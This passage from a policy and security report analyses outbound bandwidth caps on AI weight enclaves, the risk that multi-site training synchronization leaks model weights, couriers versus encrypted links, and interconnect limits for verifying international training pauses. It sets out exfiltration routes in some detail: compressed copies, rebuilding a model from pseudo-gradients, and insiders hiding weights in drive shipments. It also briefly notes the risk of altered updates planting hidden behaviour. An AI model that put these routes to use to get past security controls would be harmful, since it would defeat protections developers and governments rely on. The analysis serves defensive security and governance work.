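However, a thief doesn't need the weights at full precision. Models often still work well at four bits per weight, and *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* (Brown and Mazeika) reports that compression designed for theft can shrink weights up to 16-fold with little loss. The table shows how this affects the cap. Its last column assumes that the sites compress each 2 TB update 100-fold, to 20 GB.

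| Smallest useful copy of the model | Time to leave at 507 kb/s | Cap that makes theft take a year | Exchanges in 90 days under that cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per weight, 2 TB | 1 year | 507 kb/s | 24 |
| 4 bits per weight, 500 GB | 3 months | 127 kb/s | 6 |
| Compressed 16-fold, 125 GB | 23 days | 32 kb/s | 1 |

At 507 kb/s, each 20 GB update takes 3.65 days to send. A developer who sets the cap by the size of the 16-bit file would therefore get 24 exchanges, but only a quarter of the intended protection if a thief would settle for a 4-bit copy. I would set the cap by the size of the smallest copy still worth stealing, though that leaves almost no capacity for exchanging updates.

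Using several enclaves weakens the protection further. Four enclaves, each capped at 507 kb/s, can together release 2 TB in three months. If one attacker might compromise all of them, the developer has to divide the permitted rate among them.

A strict cap also restricts ordinary use of the model. If each running copy writes 50 tokens a second at four bytes a token, 507 kb/s carries the output of only about 320 copies. At 0.1 bits a token, it would carry about 100,000. The draft's main use case is a developer close to automating its own AI research, and such a developer would need to compress the output heavily or keep most of it inside the enclave.

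### Anthropic's outbound limits

Anthropic already uses limits of this kind, though with less ambitious aims. Its 2025 report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* described "preliminary" limits on data leaving the systems that hold its weights, and called them more experimental than its other new controls. Introducing them had already forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until a thief could hardly finish stealing the weights before someone noticed, and said it might eventually have to move the weights to isolated networks.

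In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that these limits make moving multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect. The company's protections as a whole are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers with new hacking methods. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the limits were still among ten listed controls that August, and Anthropic said that no frontier developer could yet withstand such attackers. The company had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six.

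Anthropic has also tried working under much stricter isolation. Its *Previous goals* describes a plan for a very small simulation of isolated networks with "green lines" for limited remote connections. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation reduces productivity, and it planned to run inference, the ordinary use of trained models, in isolated environments soon. The prototypes did not focus on matching physical security, and the announced plan concerns inference, so it provides little evidence about training across isolated sites.

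### Why synchronization can leak the model

The SL5 draft does not discuss the following problem, which is an inference from how training works. If the sites exchange enough information to keep their replicas in step, anyone who can read all of it can build another replica. After n rounds,

current weights = starting weights − (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)

Each u is the change the outer optimizer makes in one round. Every site calculates u from the exchanged updates and the optimizer's settings. A thief with the same information can calculate the same model, and compressing the updates doesn't prevent this if the sites themselves train from the compressed versions.

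When a model is pretrained from scratch, the starting weights offer little protection. Software usually generates them from a random seed of a few bytes, which is too small for any practical cap on outgoing data to stop. To reconstruct the trained model, a thief therefore needs the seed, the settings and the updates.

In the reference run with a cap of 507 kb/s, each of the four sites sends 24 updates of 20 GB, for a total of 1.92 TB. Someone who can decrypt this traffic has the finished model by about day 90, although the developer set the cap to make theft take a year. The theft adds no traffic at the enclave boundaries, so checking for unusual volumes there would not reveal it.

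Encryption should prevent this, but the cap is meant to protect the weights when other defences have failed. A higher cap makes the problem worse. If sites can send an update compressed 100-fold every day, the full 16-bit weights can leave in 100 days and a four-bit copy in 25. The stricter cap isn't much use for training either, because it would make each round last 3.65 days, far longer than any tested.

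The weights are safer when training starts from a secret, finished model. Couriers can deliver that model once, and the sites then exchange only small changes. Low-rank adapters and the scores exchanged in evolution strategies are of little use without the model they apply to. The cap therefore protects the large starting model, but it can't protect the improvements against someone who already has that model. Developers who start from openly published weights don't get this protection.

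Text is also easier to check than updates. The method in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) estimates how likely it is that the claimed model generated each token without tampering. The estimates put an upper limit on how much stolen information an attacker could hide in normal responses. To check a whole pseudo-gradient in a similar way, the developer would have to repeat the training that produced it, though repeating a random sample of steps might catch some tampering.

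### Couriers compared with encrypted fibre

*Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* points out that weights can leave a datacenter only through its network connection or physically, for example on a hard drive. In Greenblatt's design, only staff leave the building, and guards search them, but a courier plan sends drives out every day. In the reference run with direct daily exchange, there would be 1,080 deliveries, and the network cap would not apply to any of them.

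The two routes have different weaknesses:

| Risk | Couriers with encrypted drives | Encrypted fibre |
|---|---|---|
| Interception | A thief needs physical access to a drive | Someone can record traffic anywhere along the route |
| Remote attack | No permanent connection, but a drive can carry malicious files | Attackers can probe the encryption devices at any time |
| Insiders | Many people handle drives | Fewer people handle data, but administrators have lasting access |
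| Loss | A missing drive exposes up to one shipment | A cut cable stops traffic without exposing its contents |
| If encryption fails | A thief gets whatever is on the drives | At 1.6 Tb/s, 2 TB can leave in ten seconds |

Encryption protects the contents on both routes. A stolen drive should be useless without its key, which ought to stay in protected hardware at the two sites. A developer could also extend the draft's two-supplier rule from network links to drives, encrypting the data twice with independent products so that a flaw in one doesn't expose it.

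Custody records have to cover the whole journey. A fast drive can be read in about two and a half minutes, so a thief could copy an update during a short stop and put the drive back. Tamper-evident seals and two couriers make this harder, and using a new key for each shipment means that a stolen key unlocks only one. If a drive goes missing, the sending site can write another copy, but the developer should treat the missing drive as stolen.

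Insiders at the writing station are a greater worry. A 245 TB drive can hold more than 120 copies of the reference model, so an insider could add the weights to a normal shipment. Checking the amount of data wouldn't catch an insider who replaced a pseudo-gradient with the 16-bit weights, because the two are the same size. The developer could use drives only slightly larger than the shipment and have a separate machine check the contents before encryption. Two people should approve each release, as the draft already requires for critical operations on protected models.

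An attacker might also alter an update to damage the model or plant hidden behaviour. Thiergart and colleagues include the integrity of models among their aims. Digital signatures can show that a file came from the right site and wasn't changed on the way, whether it travelled by road or fibre, but they don't help if the sending site is compromised. Receiving sites should therefore compare each update with the others and test the averaged model before accepting it. They should also read incoming drives on an isolated machine.

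Neither route removes the added risk of keeping the weights at several sites, so one large site is better for secrecy. If each of four sites independently had a 2% chance of a successful theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be 7.8%. More sites also mean more staff and equipment to vet. Extra copies make the model harder to destroy by sabotage or fire, but a sealed backup not used in training can provide the same benefit.

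### Whether encryption devices can resist a state

The first argument for allowing fibre is that the draft already relies on encrypted links to carry valuable research and model outputs across the wider SL5 network. Thiergart and colleagues require two devices for these links, following the "Rule of Two" of the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency. The devices come from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one company's hardware or key management should not expose the traffic.

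With government help, a developer might get devices with the NSA's Type 1 certification, which is stricter than the FIPS 140-3 Level 3 that the draft requires. These devices are available to government and its contractors. A well-run link would also avoid carrying drives between sites, which involves many people. Against criminals or ordinary corporate spies, encrypted fibre is probably safer and simpler.

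The attacker in the draft is much stronger, a state's top-priority operation. Such an attacker might find flaws in both devices, compromise both suppliers, or steal the keys. A link gives the attacker a permanent target, and if both devices fail, an uncapped link leaves no time to respond. Encryption also can't distinguish a legitimate update from stolen weights sent by a computer inside the enclave, so the receiving enclave would still have to contain any stolen weights.

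Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether Level 3 devices are enough or whether developers need Type 1. Nor have they settled how to provide backups for devices that block all traffic when they fail. A developer would need to solve the backup problem before relying on a link for training, since one such failure could stop the run.

The ban on fast links is a reasonable response to this threat until someone shows that the encryption devices can withstand it. Its main benefit is keeping the cap intact, but frequent couriers reduce that benefit. The ban protects the weights best if the developer responds by training at one site. It protects them less if the developer replaces every network exchange with a drive carried by courier, and it could make theft easier if the courier operation is carelessly run.

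### What RAND and NIST propose

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) offers a stricter design for level 5 facilities that run trained models. These facilities separate their systems into tightly controlled parts and use data diodes, hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. Their critical components are simple enough to check with formal methods, which prove mathematically that a component behaves as specified.

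RAND says developers can build such facilities now with proven technology, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for many other uses.

The design doesn't solve the problem of training across sites. Two diodes could carry updates in opposite directions between a pair of enclaves, but the outgoing one would still carry enough information to rebuild the model. Fixed software would also seriously constrain engineers who need to change a training run. The design fits better after training, when a courier can deliver the finished weights to the secure facility once and only queries and answers need to cross its boundary.

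NIST's July 2026 draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), is broader and less strict. It compares AI datacenters with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, and divides the computing environment into four zones: computing, storage, outside access and management. It analyses threats and gives basic recommendations as groundwork for later guidelines, which private companies could follow voluntarily. The public comment period ended on September 25.

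The NIST draft leaves out the site perimeter, the building, the supply chain and personnel, which a related project will cover. A developer needs to consider all four to compare couriers with fibre. Guo and Tomlinson also describe storage systems that may share models with outside parties, as many commercial datacenters need to. An SL5 weight enclave could not allow that for a protected model. A developer who follows NIST's reference design would therefore still have to redesign its storage and outside connections to meet the SL5 draft.

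## Whether limits on links can restrain AI training

Some governance researchers want to cap network links to help verify agreements between governments not to train larger models. Each government would want evidence that the others were complying, but few would let foreign inspectors read their code or their users' conversations. A cap could provide some of that evidence. Running a finished model takes far less traffic between groups of chips than training one, so a low enough cap would hinder training while still allowing inference.

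### From fixed sets to capped pods

In a 2024 RAND paper, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues introduced the "fixed set", a small group of chips with fast connections to each other that can't easily be networked with any others. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests encrypting the connections between chips, which could limit how many chips work together and prove to an outsider how a cluster is put together. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly proposes that chips connect only to others on an approved list. Network-limited chips might also allow finer export controls. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that countries could sell them to states that may not buy ordinary chips.

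These proposals all need new features in the chips or their built-in software. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a version for chips already in use. The operator divides a datacenter into pods of perhaps 128 chips. Each pod has a fast internal network, and a physical switch limits its connection to everything else to either a very low data rate or the normal one. Inspectors check the switches in person and by camera, without needing to see the model, the data or the code.

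### The gap between training and inference traffic

In inference, each pod answers its own requests and has no gradients to exchange with the others. Scher and Thiergart estimated how much traffic this saves for Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, on pods of 128 Nvidia H100 chips:

training: 812 GB ÷ 6.2 seconds per step = 131 GB/s in each direction

inference: 40,000 tokens per second × 17 bits = 85 kB/s

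Training needs about 1.5 million times more traffic than inference. Low-communication methods shrink this gap, so Scher and Thiergart assumed that a developer could exchange data 100 times less often and send 100 times less each time. Training would then need 13.1 MB/s. A cap of 1 Mb/s (125 kB/s) would still allow inference but would make even this training about 100 times slower.

At that rate, however, loading the model into a pod would take 75 days. The switch therefore has to open periodically, perhaps every 48 hours, and the inspectors need some assurance about what passes through while it is open. One solution is to send new weights through a server the inspectors trust, which checks that the operator is allowed to load them.

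### Caps inside a datacenter and caps between datacenters

The SL5 draft puts its cap around a whole weight enclave, which may hold hundreds of thousands of chips. Such a cap can't restrain a developer with a large enough campus unless governments also limit the size of each datacenter. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) accordingly lists two kinds of unauthorised datacenter for inspectors to look for: those above an agreed computing capacity and those above an agreed networking limit. Caps on small pods don't need a limit on datacenter size, because they restrict a large campus as much as a small one.

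Restraining training and preventing model theft require different caps. Scher and Thiergart point out that a ten-hour wait for each gradient might discourage training across pods, but a model that a thief can copy in ten hours is not secure. A site with 100,000 chips would have about 780 pods of 128 chips, which at 1 Mb/s each could together send out the reference model's 2 TB in under six hours. A government that wanted to achieve both aims would need a cap on every pod and, relative to the site's size, a much tighter cap on the site as a whole.

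### MIRI's prototype

In July 2026, the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, published a small working version of an interconnect limit in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026). It used two servers with two Nvidia A100 GPUs each and a 100 Gb/s Ethernet link between them. Software on each server counted the data going in and out and raised an alert when the rate stayed too high.

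They ran training jobs that an agreement might forbid, inference jobs that it would allow, and a DiLoCo run with 500 steps between exchanges:

| Job | Traffic between the nodes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | about 1 GB/s in one test, 2 to 3 GB/s in others |
| Text inference | about 10 kB/s on average |
| Image generation | peaks of about 700 kB/s |
| DiLoCo, H = 500 | almost none between exchanges, peaks of 150 to 200 MB/s |

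DiLoCo cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but its traffic peaks were still thousands of times higher than the average for text inference. An alert set at 1 MB/s easily detected it. A hard cap at the same rate would have kept the ordinary training runs from finishing in a reasonable time.

Image generation came closest to triggering a false alarm. Video generation caused less traffic because each clip takes so long to compute. A limit therefore has to suit what a cluster serves, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect operators with unusual needs to negotiate a higher one.

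By their estimate, a developer's engineers could install monitors and limiters like these in a couple of person-weeks. The traffic counts reveal little about users or models, and officials without a technical background can understand the principle behind the system.

The test is limited as evidence about a real agreement, though. It used four GPUs running small models, a much smaller setup than a production cluster. The monitoring software runs on the operator's own machines, so the operator could falsify the results. The only low-communication method tested was a basic form of DiLoCo. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning or the training of low-rank adapters, and they say the cap may not work against either. Aaron Scher, who had proposed the method, also supervised the project. The prototype does show that traffic distinguishes pretraining from inference when the operator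 reports honestly, which may be enough for companies that want to reassure a domestic regulator. It provides very little evidence about whether the method would catch a state determined to cheat.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also did not account for experiments, which take up most of a developer's research computing and may not resemble either a large training run or ordinary inference. An agreement would have to specify which chips remain uncapped for experiments and how inspectors should monitor those chips.

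### How low the cap can be

A cap has to be above the traffic that inference needs, and estimates of that traffic have risen. In Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a company that sells verification technology proposes a much looser cap than the other two works:

| Work | Pod | Inference traffic per pod | Proposed cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 GPUs | 0.7 Mb/s | 1 Mb/s |
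| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 72 GPUs | about 11 Mb/s | 1 to 10 Mb/s |
| Lucid Computing | 72 GPUs | up to 48 Mb/s for text, 480 Mb/s with many images | 1,000 Mb/s |

Part of the increase comes from newer chips and software, which process many more tokens per second. The rest comes from allowances for images and the overhead of sending each request. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a busy modern pod would slightly exceed the top of their proposed range. A cap set in 2024 would therefore already restrict permitted work, and each time governments raise the cap, they also make training easier. Compressing text before it leaves a pod would help. Scher and Thiergart think this could probably shrink tokens to less than one bit each.

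### How much a cap would slow training

Lucid Computing estimates that its design would make a forbidden training run take at least 350 times as many GPU-hours, with central estimates of 1,000 to 10,000 times. The calculation assumes that the forbidden model has 60 trillion parameters and that the pods are just large enough to serve a model with 6 trillion, which is Lucid's guess at the size of Anthropic's Fable.

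Most of the slowdown comes from this difference in size. Training the larger model takes about 36 times as much fast memory as one pod has, so the model must be spread over many pods, and intermediate results must cross the capped links many times for every token. The cap might cut each pod's rate from about 12,000 tokens a second to about 55. The design also includes a router that sends every request to a random pod, which makes it hard for one pod to pass data to another. Lucid estimates the slowdown without the router at roughly 25 to 220 times, depending on how far the intermediate results can be compressed.

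If the minimum estimate is right, a run that would normally take 32,000 GPUs three months would take 720,000 GPUs about four years. But nobody has built the design or tried to defeat it, an AI research tool produced the estimates, and Lucid has a commercial interest in the result. The company mostly chose assumptions that favour a cheater, though, and it gives the formulas. All the figures also depend directly on the cap, so if governments allowed ten times the bandwidth, the slowdown would be a tenth as large.

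There is a good case, based mainly on reinforcement learning, that a cap alone would hardly slow AI development. Generating rollouts is inference, and a device that only counts bytes can't distinguish a rollout from an answer to a customer. Scher and Thiergart accept that the cap might not slow training much if developers came to spend most of their training compute on generating text to learn from. The cap would still delay the delivery of new weights to the pods, but research on reinforcement learning over slow links has already made those deliveries much smaller.

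These two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they start from different assumptions:

| Assumption | Leads to a large slowdown | Leads to a small slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the forbidden model | Far too large for one pod | Fits in one pod |
| Training stage | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning on an existing model |
| Compression | About as good as published methods | Much better than published methods |
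| Accuracy of verification | Inspectors know of every chip and every link | Some chips or some traffic escape notice |

Lucid Computing doesn't claim that its design covers models that fit in one pod, or fine-tuning and reinforcement learning inside one. The reference model would fit comfortably in a pod. An agreement that relied on such a cap on links might therefore stop developers from pretraining a much larger model but let them keep improving the ones they had. The value of that agreement depends on how much of the danger comes from larger models and how much from further training of existing ones.

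More accurate verification could narrow the disagreement. A network tap records a pod's traffic. To check that the declared model produced the answers, inspectors rerun a sample of the requests on computers that both sides trust. Unlike a cap, this can reveal that a pod is running a different model. Lucid agrees that taps with such checks give stronger guarantees if they work properly. But both sides must trust the checking computers with model weights and private conversations, and the checks must allow for small random differences between runs of the same model. Lucid therefore proposes its cap as a first phase that governments could install quickly, with taps to follow. That order makes sense, provided nobody treats the cap alone as sufficient against reinforcement learning.

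Even the first phase would disrupt a developer's work. In Lucid's design, a pod only runs inference. To search the web or run a program, a model would have to send a request to another machine and receive the result as a new input. Engineers could no longer debug, fine-tune or install software inside the pods.

### What multi-site training means for compute thresholds

Existing laws set thresholds based on total training compute. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 sets transparency and incident-reporting rules for developers who use more than 10²⁶. From October 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order also required reports above 10²⁶. The reference run, at about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, would exceed all of these thresholds.

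A threshold on total training operations still applies when a run is split over several sites. If anything, it is stricter on multi-site training, because some of the compute is wasted. At an efficiency of 0.6, a multi-site run of 10²⁶ operations produces a model only as good as one trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations at a single site. Enforcing the threshold is difficult because a regulator has to know that the run is happening.

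Other proposals cover clusters of chips instead of training runs. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes an international agreement under which owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if links of more than 25 Gb/s connect them, or if they are networked to work on the same job. Link speed is a weak test because several published multi-site runs used much slower links. MIRI has therefore added a memory threshold of 1,280 GB, the amount in 16 H100s. It estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many locations, which makes discovery more likely.

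Kryś and colleagues argue that policymakers should treat distributed and decentralised training as separate problems. Distributed training mostly helps leading developers keep their lead, while decentralised training is harder to detect and could leave governments with no one they can order to stop. They also see benefits in decentralised training, such as access to private data that its owners would never share, and less concentration of power.

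They do not think either kind makes chip controls obsolete. Low-communication methods change where the computing happens but not how much of it a frontier model needs, and large companies can adopt any method the decentralised projects invent. They therefore expect export controls to remain useful, and suggest extending them to cover networking equipment inside servers and the speed of chip memory. They also call for cloud companies to check more carefully who their customers are and what they run.

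Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers quoted in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, are also not alarmed by distributed training. Only about a dozen companies own enough datacenters for a frontier run, even one split across several locations, and governments can track their chip purchases. The article adds that reinforcement learning could weaken this argument, because it reduces the need for large facilities and visible fibre construction between them.

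Rahman, who works at MIRI, is more worried, and concludes that distributed training could produce models above every existing or proposed compute threshold on hardware below every proposed monitoring threshold. Rahman's assessment of the possible countermeasures looks like this:

| Countermeasure | Against companies and other non-state groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else | Recommended |
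|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | high | medium | low | yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | high | low | very low | yes |
| Memory threshold for clusters | medium | medium | low | yes |
| Inspections at short notice | medium | medium | low | yes |
| Caps on internet connections | high | low | extreme | no |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | very low | very low | medium | no |

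These ratings are judgements, and no single measure gets more than a medium rating against a state. Rahman argues that the measures reinforce each other. An operation that has to use more locations also needs more staff, any of whom might report it, and more chips, which makes it more likely that someone checking a registry will notice chips missing from their declared locations.

The rejected caps are on the ordinary internet lines that households and businesses use. Capping pods in a declared AI datacenter is a different measure, but it depends on the same registry, because inspectors can throttle only the chips they know about.

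A developer who follows the SL5 draft would cause few difficulties for a registry, because each of its sites would be large, guarded and well documented. Governments would need to count the sites as one training run even though no fast link connects them, so an agreement should cover drives carried between sites as well as networks. The custody records that a secure courier operation already keeps would help inspectors check this.

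### How long a cap would hold

Researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication, so any fixed cap gets weaker. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) support a system for halting large training runs. They expect fixed sets to help in the near term but call long-term reliance on them "increasingly questionable". Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful. They think it unlikely that sending gradients will ever take as little bandwidth as sending tokens, although governments may have to revise the cap.

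Published results allow a rough estimate for pretraining. DiLoCo reduced traffic 500-fold in 2023. In 2025, SparseLoCo reduced it about 2,000-fold by running 250 steps between exchanges and compressing each exchange about eightfold. Both figures come from models with about half a billion parameters or fewer. At 1 Mb/s, a 2,000-fold reduction would still leave Scher and Thiergart's Llama example about 500 times too slow. The slowdown would be closer to 50-fold for the larger model and faster chips in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimate, if the cap were raised to the 11 Mb/s required for inference.

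A fourfold improvement in two years means traffic halves each year. At that pace, a 50-fold slowdown would last five to six years. If AI systems made this research ten times faster, it would last about seven months. The estimate is very rough, because it leaves out the loss of quality from training separate replicas on hundreds of pods, which would strengthen the cap, and because nobody knows whether exchanges can keep shrinking at this rate.

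Better methods also reduce the compute needed to train a given model, regardless of the links. If this requirement fell threefold a year while traffic halved, a developer would make up for a 50-fold slowdown in a little over two years, or in under three months if research went ten times faster. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* concludes that a lasting halt may have to restrict research on algorithms as well as compute. Restrictions on research would be much harder to verify, because this research can consist of many small experiments that each fit inside a single pod.

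Governments can at least tighten or remove caps in network equipment quickly, unlike limits built into chips. But this also makes an agreement easier to abandon, since an operator only has to change some switches and cables. A cap therefore seems better suited to a pause of a year or two, while governments prepare stronger checks, than to a permanent limit. If AI is already speeding up research severalfold when the pause begins, the cap may not stay effective for even a year.
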